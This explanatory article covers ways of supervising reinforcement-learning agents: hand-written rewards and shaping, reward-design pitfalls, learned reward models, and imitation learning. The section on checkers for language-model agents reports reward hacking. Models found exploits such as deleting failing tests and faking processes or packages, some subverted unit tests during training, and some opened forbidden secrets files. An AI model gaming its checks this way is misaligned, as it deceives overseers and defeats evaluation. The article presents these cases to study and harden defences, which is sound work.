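# Training agents from binary preferences and intermediate supervision instead of hand-engineered rewards

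## Agents, rewards and the kinds of human supervision

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a program that controls a robot or plays a game) learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score, called the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an Atari game keeps a running score and a board game ends with a winner, while tasks such as answering emails or running a business come with no reward function. The objective of such a task exists only in the intentions of the people who want it done. They can convey it by writing a program that scores the agent, showing the agent how to do the task, or judging the agent's own attempts. The choice affects how much skilled time a project needs and how the finished agent is likely to go wrong.

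### The reinforcement learning loop

A robot arm clearing a table receives an observation several times a second, made up of camera images, the angles of its joints, and whether the gripper is open. It responds with an action, such as a small movement of each joint. The action may move a cup or knock it over, and the arm then receives a new observation. In the textbook version of this setup, the arm also receives a reward, which is a number for the step it just took. The reward might be 1 when a plate lands in the tray and 0 at nearly every other step.

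An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A *trajectory* is the record of observations and actions over one attempt at a task, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. These terms also apply to an agent built on a language model. Its observations are text and the results of commands, its actions are the next words or commands it produces, and its trajectory is the transcript.

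A little notation makes the goal exact. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps of a trajectory τ. Its return is

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same policy can produce different trajectories, because the table differs from one meal to the next and because many policies choose actions partly at random. Training therefore aims at the policy π with the highest average return, J(π) = E[R(τ)].

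The algorithm raises the average of r however r is defined, so if r rewards the wrong behavior, the policy will become good at that behavior. And if the only reward comes at the end, when the table is clear, the algorithm has to work out which of several thousand small movements led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and much of the difference between kinds of supervision is whether the person or the algorithm has to solve it.

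### Writing, performing or recognising

A *hand-engineered reward* is a program, written by people, that scores the agent's behaviour, together with any sensors or tests the program reads. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) describes one for almost exactly this job, in which a robot arm has to place dinnerware upright in a tray while leaving room for the remaining objects. The score for progress is the share of objects in the tray, and success means all of them are there. This takes a line or two of code once the objects' positions are known. As worded, however, the score does not depend on whether a cup stands upright or on the sauce on the tablecloth. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains more generally that a program can compute the distance to an object from measured positions, but that cleanliness requires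 other evidence.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of cleaning a table. They warned that a simple reward that roughly captures the intended behaviour will often produce an agent that scores well without doing what people wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. To avoid it, the person who writes the reward has to define the goal in terms of what the sensors can measure, and completely enough that no easier substitute scores as well as the intended behaviour.

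In a *demonstration*, an expert clears the table by steering the arm remotely or moving it by hand, and the agent learns to imitate the recording, so nobody has to define "clean". The expert must be skilled at controlling the robot's body, which may have little in common with a human one. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave two cases where demonstration fails: robots with more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle, and tasks such as flying a simulated helicopter, where the person must already be an expert to control the agent at all. Some projects therefore lack *expert access*, the ability to obtain demonstrations or to ask an expert during training what to do in a given situation.

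The remaining option is to let the robot try and have a person judge the result. The person might watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is a *comparison*, or look at the table afterwards and say whether the robot succeeded (yes or no), which is a *success label*. The person only needs to recognise good work. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) treats rewards and demonstrations as the two classical ways to specify a task. It compares a person who gives this kind of feedback to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose feedback still helps the athlete.

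The case for having people judge outcomes rests on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. This is hard to dispute for a task like clearing a table, but it isn't true of every task. If the agent's whole output is a yes or a no, checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues argued that evaluation is easier again once the user also wants an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to assess than to compose. Their argument depends on the user being able to follow the explanation, so the assumption should be checked for each task.

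People can also judge qualities that are hard to program. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot set a dining table with plates, a cup and cutlery. The data for that task consisted of 100 demonstrations and 270 attempts. People compared 325 pairs drawn from this data on five criteria, making 1,625 separate judgments. Annotators in the project could also name their own criteria, which included the quality of the plating and whether the robot had damaged the toast.

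As the 100 demonstrations suggest, working systems combine several kinds of supervision. Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso using demonstrations, expert corrections during the robots' own attempts, and a yes-or-no label for each attempt (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026, *π*0.6*). One of the robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

### Two meanings of "intermediate"

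Comparisons and success labels often go under the heading of intermediate supervision, and the word "intermediate" can mean two things.

A comparison between two behaviours is a middle ground between a written reward and a demonstration. It evaluates behaviour the agent produced, as a written reward does, but like a demonstration it draws on a person's knowledge of the case at hand instead of a formula. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) made an early argument for this middle ground. It was motivated by swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole. An expert can hardly write a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate its part, but can still rank two runs of the swarm.

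"Intermediate" can also refer to the middle of an attempt. If attempts are judged only at the end, a robot that puts nine of ten objects in the tray and drops the last one gets the same "no" as a robot that never moves. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a verdict at the end cannot show whether the behaviour at a given moment is advancing the task, changing nothing or undoing earlier progress. The problem is worse in longer tasks, because successes are rarer and the robot makes more decisions before it gets any feedback. Judging the attempt piece by piece shows which parts advanced the task and which did not.

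*Intermediate supervision* here covers both meanings: it takes in every signal that asks less of people than writing a reward or performing the task. *Step-level supervision* is the kind that judges parts of an attempt and not only its result. The two meanings overlap because they answer separate questions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify feedback by the person's involvement (watching, acting, or sharing control with the agent) and, independently, by its granularity (a whole attempt, a segment or a single step). Laid out that way, the main signals look like this:

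| Signal | What a person does | What the signal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered reward | Writes a scoring program | Whatever the sensors can measure, at any moment |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Every action of an attempt |
| Expert correction | Takes over when the agent errs | The stretch where it erred |
| Success label | Answers yes or no | The result |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two | Whole attempts or short segments |
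| Step judgment | Judges one step or stretch | Part of an attempt |

Supervision can be intermediate in what it requires of the person and in which part of an attempt it concerns. Comparing two complete attempts at the table is intermediate only in the first way. Comparing two clips a second or two long, or the table before and after a single movement, is intermediate in both. An expert correction concerns the middle of an attempt but requires full skill at the task, so it belongs with expert access.

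Training can also turn one kind of signal into another. Amin and colleagues labelled each attempt only at the end, then trained a network on the labelled attempts to estimate, at any moment, how much longer the task would take. Its estimates revealed mistakes partway through, such as when a robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had just folded. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 learned models that evaluate robot behaviour by what they estimate, including whether the task is done, how far along it is, and which of two executions is better. An output of 0.8 therefore needs careful interpretation. It could mean that there is a four-in-five chance the table is clear, that four-fifths of the objects are in the tray, or only that this attempt ranks above one with 0.7.

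### Why people cannot score every action

In most tasks, a person who can recognise good behaviour still can't enter a reward at each step, because the steps come too quickly. Knox and Stone concluded, from experience and from studies of human response times, that a trainer can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when several occur each second. An engineer can slow down a simulator, but not a physical event such as a glass falling. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent would have to stop learning while it waited for each score, and that people find it hard to give numerical scores consistently.

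The larger obstacle is the amount of behavior a person would have to watch. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games for 50 million steps per run, at about 15 steps per second of play. Watching one run in full would take roughly 926 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. For each run, people made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips. Those clips total 275,000 steps, so people saw at most 0.55% of what the agent did.

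A *reward model* is a network that takes in a piece of behaviour and predicts a score. It is trained on judgments, made by people or another machine, of a small share of the agent's experience. Once its scores agree well enough with those judgments, it provides the reward for every step, including steps that nobody judged. In the 2017 system, three processes ran at the same time: the policy trained on the current predicted reward, the software sent pairs of clips from that training to people, and the reward model was trained to fit the answers collected so far.

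Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns by practice. The person only evaluates outcomes, so the algorithm has to handle credit assignment. Engineers can also test the reward model on its own, and when a robot fails they can check whether the reward model misjudged the table or the policy lacked the skill to clear it. An obvious weakness is that the scores for the other 99% or so of the agent's experience are extrapolations, and training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it does so only because the reward model is wrong.

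Some methods adjust the policy directly from human judgments instead of training a reward model first. Kaufmann and colleagues write that this approach was rare for a long time, until work on language models revived interest in it.

### From clicker training to language models

Early work on learning from human approval stayed close to animal training. Knox and Stone describe predecessors who used dog trainers' clicker method to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs, and a software character named Cobot that learned from users' reactions in an online virtual world. In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), a person's feedback trained an agent to play Tetris, and by its third game the agent was clearing more than 50 lines on average. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours, and a year later Akrour and colleagues found that a couple of dozen rankings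 were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems. These methods relied on simple scoring formulas over summary features of behaviour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks to learn from preferences and taught agents much more complex behaviour in Atari games and on simulated robots. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, in 2021 and 2022, from researchers who were training language models on people's rankings of the models' answers. It first meant learning from relative judgments, but Kaufmann and colleagues now use it for almost any feedback that defines an agent's objective. In robotics, many newer reward models start from large pretrained vision and language networks. Liang and colleagues describe the aim as one shared reward model that takes an instruction such as "clear the table" and scores the attempt, in place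 of a new reward for every task.

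## Writing the reward function by hand

An engineer who writes a reward for the table-clearing arm first decides what to measure, such as the number of objects in the tray. The engineer then builds a way to measure it, because the arm's cameras produce pixels, not object counts, and writes code that turns the measurements into a number. After training a policy on that number, the engineer watches what the policy does and revises the code, usually several times.

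### Choosing what to measure, and measuring it

A hand-written reward function can require many measurements. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The engineer has to quantify each and combine them into one score, although a passenger, a regulator and a cyclist would each weigh them differently. If the reward covers progress but not comfort, the agent receives no penalty for braking violently. Overlapping measures also distort the score, since penalizing both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice.

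In a simulator, the reward program can read every object's position directly, but a real robot needs equipment to measure what the reward depends on. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects had installed: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion-capture or computer-vision systems to follow objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. A thermal camera for tracking liquids can't tell whether a door is open, so each new task needs its own equipment, and the robot can learn only where someone has set that equipment up. Singh and colleagues also point out that learning directly from camera images was supposed to make hand-built perception unnecessary, but a hand-written reward requires it again.

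A hand-written reward for a single task is often simple. Liang and colleagues describe the conventional robot reward as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. The effort grows with every task, so writing rewards by hand is practical for a factory robot with one job but much less so for a household robot with hundreds.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

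A success condition on its own makes a *sparse* reward: 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy may almost never succeed by chance, and without successes the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 12 simulated tabletop tasks. Policies trained on the sparse reward succeeded 17% of the time on average, compared with 74% for policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written *dense* rewards, which also give credit for partial progress.

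Adding rewards that guide the agent towards success is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change the task. Suppose an agent starts five squares from a goal worth 10 points, and the designer adds a bonus of +1 for every move towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. Walking straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. Stepping forward and back earns 1 point every two moves, so 100 moves of pacing earn 50 points and the agent never arrives. Walking in circles also earns points, because half of each lap leads towards the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) describes this case in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

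The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form, *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s that expresses how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and let γ be 1. A move closer earns +1 and a move away earns −1, so every loop sums to zero. The direct route still earns 15 points, and pacing now earns nothing.

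The guarantee also holds when γ is below 1. Adding up the discounted bonuses over an attempt of T moves makes all the intermediate potentials cancel:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term on the right vanishes if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, or if the attempt runs so long that γᵀ is negligible. The remaining term depends only on the starting point, which the policy does not control. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. If a time limit ends an attempt at a spot with a non-zero potential, and the learning algorithm treats that as a true ending, the first term remains and the best policy may change.

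Several learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for these algorithms, adding potential-based bonuses produces the same updates as starting the estimates at the potential and adding no bonus. The potential therefore influences which actions the agent tries first. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning, but it does not change which behavior is optimal.

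Many engineers use shaping bonuses without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct bonuses. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that they reviewed. It rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is a reasonable habit but can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from giving room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely, none separated the shaping bonuses from the true objective.

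### Trial and error

To test a reward function before any training, Knox and colleagues suggest choosing two outcomes that everybody would rank the same way and calculating the score of each. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They had enough detail to calculate both scores for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 2 points for a collision, a car that crashes after 5 kilometres scores 3 points and the parked car scores 0.

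A larger penalty corrects the ranking, but its size still determines how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward. With a penalty of 100 points and 1 point per kilometre, driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 100 kilometres, so any policy that crashes less often than that scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine functions. By their rough estimate, even under the most cautious function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score higher than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety doesn't matter, and a light penalty can be reasonable because a beginner policy may learn never to move under a heavy one. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

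A few minutes' arithmetic would have exposed these faults before publication. But all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, adjusting weights or terms until the trained policy looked satisfactory. That method catches faults that show up in the policy at hand, but it doesn't reveal what the reward would favour under a different algorithm or with longer training.

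*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The study also observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, as they each spent an hour designing rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

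Any of the available algorithms could have learned the task from a sparse reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and they tried 4.1 versions on average. In the end, 53% submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0), being both was worst (−1.0), and being hungry but not thirsty was mildly good (0.3). With those rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at each step. Like this participant, 83% ranked situations by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

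The second common fault was *overfitting*, which here means tuning the reward to one particular learning setup. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward the participants had tried. Of the 22 participants to whom the test applied, 15 (68%) had abandoned a version that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the abandoned version scored 138,092 over all of training and the submitted one scored 1,031. In a larger computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

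Booth and colleagues list their use of a single grid world as a limitation, and it provides little evidence about robots. Their result is still reason to doubt any comparison between two algorithms on a reward that someone tuned for one of them. Knox and colleagues would allow trial and error in two cases: when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term, and when watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic check. It measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, so it is only as reliable as that person's judgments.

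### Tests and checkers for language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, the hand-engineered reward is usually a program that runs after the attempt. For coding tasks, the program runs *unit tests*, which feed the code known inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. For mathematics problems, an *answer checker* compares the final answer with a stored one. For office or system administration work, engineers build an *environment*, a sealed-off computer with files, databases and imitation services, and the checker inspects the state the agent leaves it in. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) gives examples of each. SWE-Gym holds 2,438 programming tasks from 11 real Python projects and gives a reward when the tests pass. τ-bench compares a database at the end of a simulated conversation with the correct final state.

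As with the thermal camera, somebody has to build one of these software environments for each kind of task, and the resulting reward is mostly sparse. Ghosh says the environments work when the only way to reach the end state is to do the task.

A checker can break that condition by checking too little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR (2026)* gives a deliberately simple example (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on such checkers). A language model has to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer made up of 1s and 2s, but the checker reads only the last two digits. A random guess has a one-in-four chance of reward and a 1-in-4,096 chance of being right, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug (2026)* describes a similar problem in programming, where a checker that runs only the tests the agent can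 see, or that accepts whatever the agent's code prints, can reward code that does not do the job. The paper recommends testing the checker on many faulty answers before training starts.

Agents can also interfere with the check, for instance by deleting the tests that fail. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the checkers' code. The models found exploits in 409 environments, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, 47 of 89 environments had at least one exploit. One task in another collection could be exploited in three separate ways, using fake software packages, fake processes or fake program files.

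Those figures count the holes that exist, and agents use them at lower rates when they aren't told to. Ghosh cites a 2026 benchmark that offered 13 models shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and the models took them between 0 and 13.9% of the time. In Ghosh's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the checker would have rewarded in 127 attempts at eight tasks with strengthened checks. Low rates are less reassuring during training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward, including an exploit first found by accident. Ghosh also points to 2025 research in which models subverted unit tests during training, and in which models that learned to cheat in programming environments began to misbehave in other ways.

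A checker can also miss a fault in how the agent reached a good result. In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent had to replace a leaked credential in a mock cloud service without opening the secrets of other services. Three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, each time because they searched the whole project for the leaked credential. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, and adding a paragraph that restated the rule at that step reduced the count to 0 of 24. But the forbidden search left no trace in the final state, so a reward based on that state would not have penalized it.

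### Strengthening the checker

Zeng and colleagues first put only the files that the agent was supposed to produce into a fresh environment and run the tests there, where the agent can't reach them. One language model, given the checker's source code, then looks for ways to exploit it, and another fixes each flaw. The system accepts a fix only if known honest solutions still pass and a model that has seen no hints can still solve the task.

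On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts against the original environments when it attacked without hints. The separate environment cut this to 30.1%, and the rounds of attack and repair cut it further to 12.1%. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, made the repairs. The share of honest attempts that passed fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. The defenses helped less when Opus 5 could read the checker's code. It still succeeded in 63.1% of those attempts, down from 99.3%.

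Ghosh's precaution is easier to copy. Ghosh uses a checker only after it scores honest solutions 1 and a set of scripted cheats 0, and adds a new script to the set for every loophole discovered. The released collection has 40 cheats of eight kinds, from faking test runs to sending out secrets in encoded form. Ghosh also has a separate process record the agent's commands, network requests and access to forbidden files, so the checker can score how the agent did the work without relying on a transcript that the agent partly wrote.

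*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench (2026)* deliberately plants known loopholes in ordinary tasks, following earlier work that used a hidden file containing the solution as bait. Reading such a file automatically counts as a hack, so nobody has to read transcripts to decide whether the agent hacked the task.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can do much of the work of revising a reward if that work consists of reading code, running it and looking at numbers. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code without its reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each. The system then returned the best candidate to GPT-4, with a record of how each term in the reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. After five rounds, the winning rewards beat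 human experts' rewards in 83% of 29 simulated environments, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Each search took up to 80 training runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

*Eureka* still relied on people to write the measure of success for each environment, which the system uses to pick the best candidate. GPT-4 mainly took over the shaping. The search therefore does not correct gaps in the success measure, as Lee and colleagues found when they asked a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with *Eureka*'s reward threw the package to the target instead.

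In Lee and colleagues' own system, a model that understands images reviews videos of each trained policy, scores the parts of the task and describes what went wrong. In one round it reported that the humanoid was leaning its torso on the box, and the revised code rewarded forward motion only while both hands were touching the box. On the 12 tabletop tasks, the system succeeded slightly more often than *Eureka* (90% against 87%). On four humanoid tasks it succeeded slightly less often, but its behaviour matched the instructions better, scoring 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

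*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* compared six such methods with equal amounts of training. The differences were mostly modest, and more elaborate search did not reliably improve results. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped, including keeping the best-scoring version of a policy from training and summarising the feedback for the language model.

The same study tested whether high scores meant good behaviour. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine reached at least three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Two of the study's authors watched recordings of the policies and judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are few, but simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place also earned comparable scores, a result that did not depend on the raters' judgement. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well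 for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one moment with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Describing the objective in more detail may not produce a better reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving without any trial runs. The rewards often matched the objective no better when the model had an extremely detailed description of it than when it had none. The researchers got closer agreement by having the model propose what to measure and then setting the weight of each measure from comparisons between imagined outcomes. Trial runs do not rule out plausible mistakes either. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should lift a pot with both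 hands, where a language model may reward the speed at which the pot rises.

### Where a written reward is the best choice

A hand-written reward is hard to improve on when success is easy to check and hard to fake. Examples include the score of a board game and problems with one correct answer, provided the checker examines the whole answer. Programming tasks also qualify when the tests are thorough and the agent cannot see or change them. So do many short manipulation tasks in simulation, where the position of every object is available and how the object got there matters little.

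In these cases code has practical advantages over a learned judge. It gives the same score for the same behaviour every time, and an engineer can read it, find the faulty term and change it. It also runs quickly. Lee and colleagues trained their tabletop policies in 2,048 simulated environments at once, and they consider large reward models too compute-intensive to run easily in that setting.

The case for writing a reward by hand weakens when it matters how the agent does the task. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles, and when a robot scratches a patient's itch, the force on the patient's arm matters as much as the scratching. Sometimes adding a sensor or a reward term is enough. For example, a simulator can measure the force on the arm, and the reward can penalise it. There may be no such measurement for "gentle" or "natural", and the two raters in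 the reward-design study agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task. Before committing to a handwritten reward, an engineer can script a few simple policies that don't do the task, such as one that rocks in place, and check how they score.

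## Learning from an expert's demonstrations and corrections

How much an agent learns from an expert depends on when the expert is available. Some projects have only a fixed set of recordings made before training. In others, the expert is available during training and can respond to situations the agent has reached by itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls these offline and online imitation learning, and notes that online access can be costly or impossible to arrange.

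### Copying a fixed set of recordings

*Behavioural cloning* treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem. The software cuts each recording into pairs, each made up of what the cameras and joint sensors registered at one moment and what the expert did next. Training then adjusts the policy until it predicts the expert's action from the observation. The most common training objective is the logarithmic loss, which adds up

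log(1 / π(a | s))

over all the pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in situation s. The robot doesn't have to move during training. In one project that Zhang and colleagues describe, a hiker wore cameras along a forest trail, a network learned to match the images to the hiker's walking direction, and a small drone then used the network to fly down the trail.

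The recordings contain only situations that the expert reached. If the arm swings slightly too far and tips a cup, it receives an image unlike anything in the recordings, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it even further from the recorded situations. This is called *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed it in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned policy kept falling off, and more laps from the human expert did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and few showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there because it had no example of how to get free.

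### The cost of a mistake over a long task

Suppose an attempt lasts T steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert reaches, the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step. The classical result, which Ross and Bagnell proved in earlier work, is that the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

εT²

The bound contains T squared because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, or a tenth of the largest possible cost. Later mistakes spoil fewer steps, and accounting for this lowers the worst case to about 5. The growth matters more than the exact figure because doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the bound to 40.

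The picture is much better if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues showed that a policy with error rate ε exceeds the expert's cost by at most

uεT

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this comes to 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning. If a wrong action takes five steps to correct, the result is 0.5. If the arm drops a glass and breaks it, no later action can repair it, so u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears.

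The two bounds measure ε in different places. For cloning it is the error rate in the expert's situations, and in the second bound it is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. A policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's recordings may err far more often once it has strayed. *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, is the procedure that Ross and colleagues designed to bring the second error rate down:

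1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that performs best on a validation test.

In the kart game, each round added one lap of data. After five rounds, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

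### A narrower gap than the classical bounds suggest

These two bounds became the standard argument for keeping an expert available to give corrections. Foster and colleagues found that much of the gap between them arises because the older analysis holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. They instead fixed the number of demonstrations and asked how likely the policy is to depart from the expert at any point in an attempt. If that probability is 10%, cloning loses at most 10% of an attempt's total value, which is 10 steps' worth in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task. The classical bound rises from 10 to 40 over the same change in length.

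They proved that, under certain conditions, the chance of a departure does not grow with the length of the task. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning falls short of the expert by at most

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest reward an attempt can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the training could choose from. If each step is worth up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method of questioning the expert during training can improve on this across the board.

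The conditions are that training uses the logarithmic loss, one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Almost every practical system uses the same parameters at every step. An exact match is harder to guarantee. A person looking at the table may react to something the robot's cameras don't show, and then no policy that relies on those cameras can copy the person perfectly. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², although in the worst case asking the expert during training doesn't prevent this growth.

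Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the clone's shortfall did not grow as the attempts got longer. But both experts were neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture, so an exact match was guaranteed to be possible. The researchers still expect online access to the expert to help in practice, and they constructed a case in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the right response to a bad first move is simple. An agent with online access can learn that response from the expert without having to master the first move.

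A robot's joint can move by any amount, so a policy never reproduces the expert's movement exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control problems that look harmless. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that settings like the one Foster and colleagues analysed are a poor fit for continuous control. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, showed no sign of it. Two remedies are fairly easy to apply. In action chunking, the policy outputs a short run of actions and carries them all out before using a new observation. The expert can also deliberately record a wider range of situations.

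### Taking over only when needed

Step 3 of DAgger suits a planning program better than a person. The robot mostly doesn't carry out the expert's answers, so a person can't see whether they would have worked. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) notes that this may lower the quality of the answers. Many recent robotics projects use a variant called human-gated DAgger, in which the robot works by itself while a person watches. When something goes wrong, the person takes control, steers the robot back to a good position and hands control back. The software adds the takeover to the training data as a new demonstration, so the expert's effort goes to the situations where the policy fails.

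How often people take over also shows how training is progressing. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a project on folding clothes, treats a falling intervention rate as a practical sign of whether more corrections are needed. In *Recova* (2026), a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile over four rounds. People took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the last. Seven attempts is a small sample, since a policy that still needed help a third of the time would have about a 6% chance of going seven attempts without a takeover.

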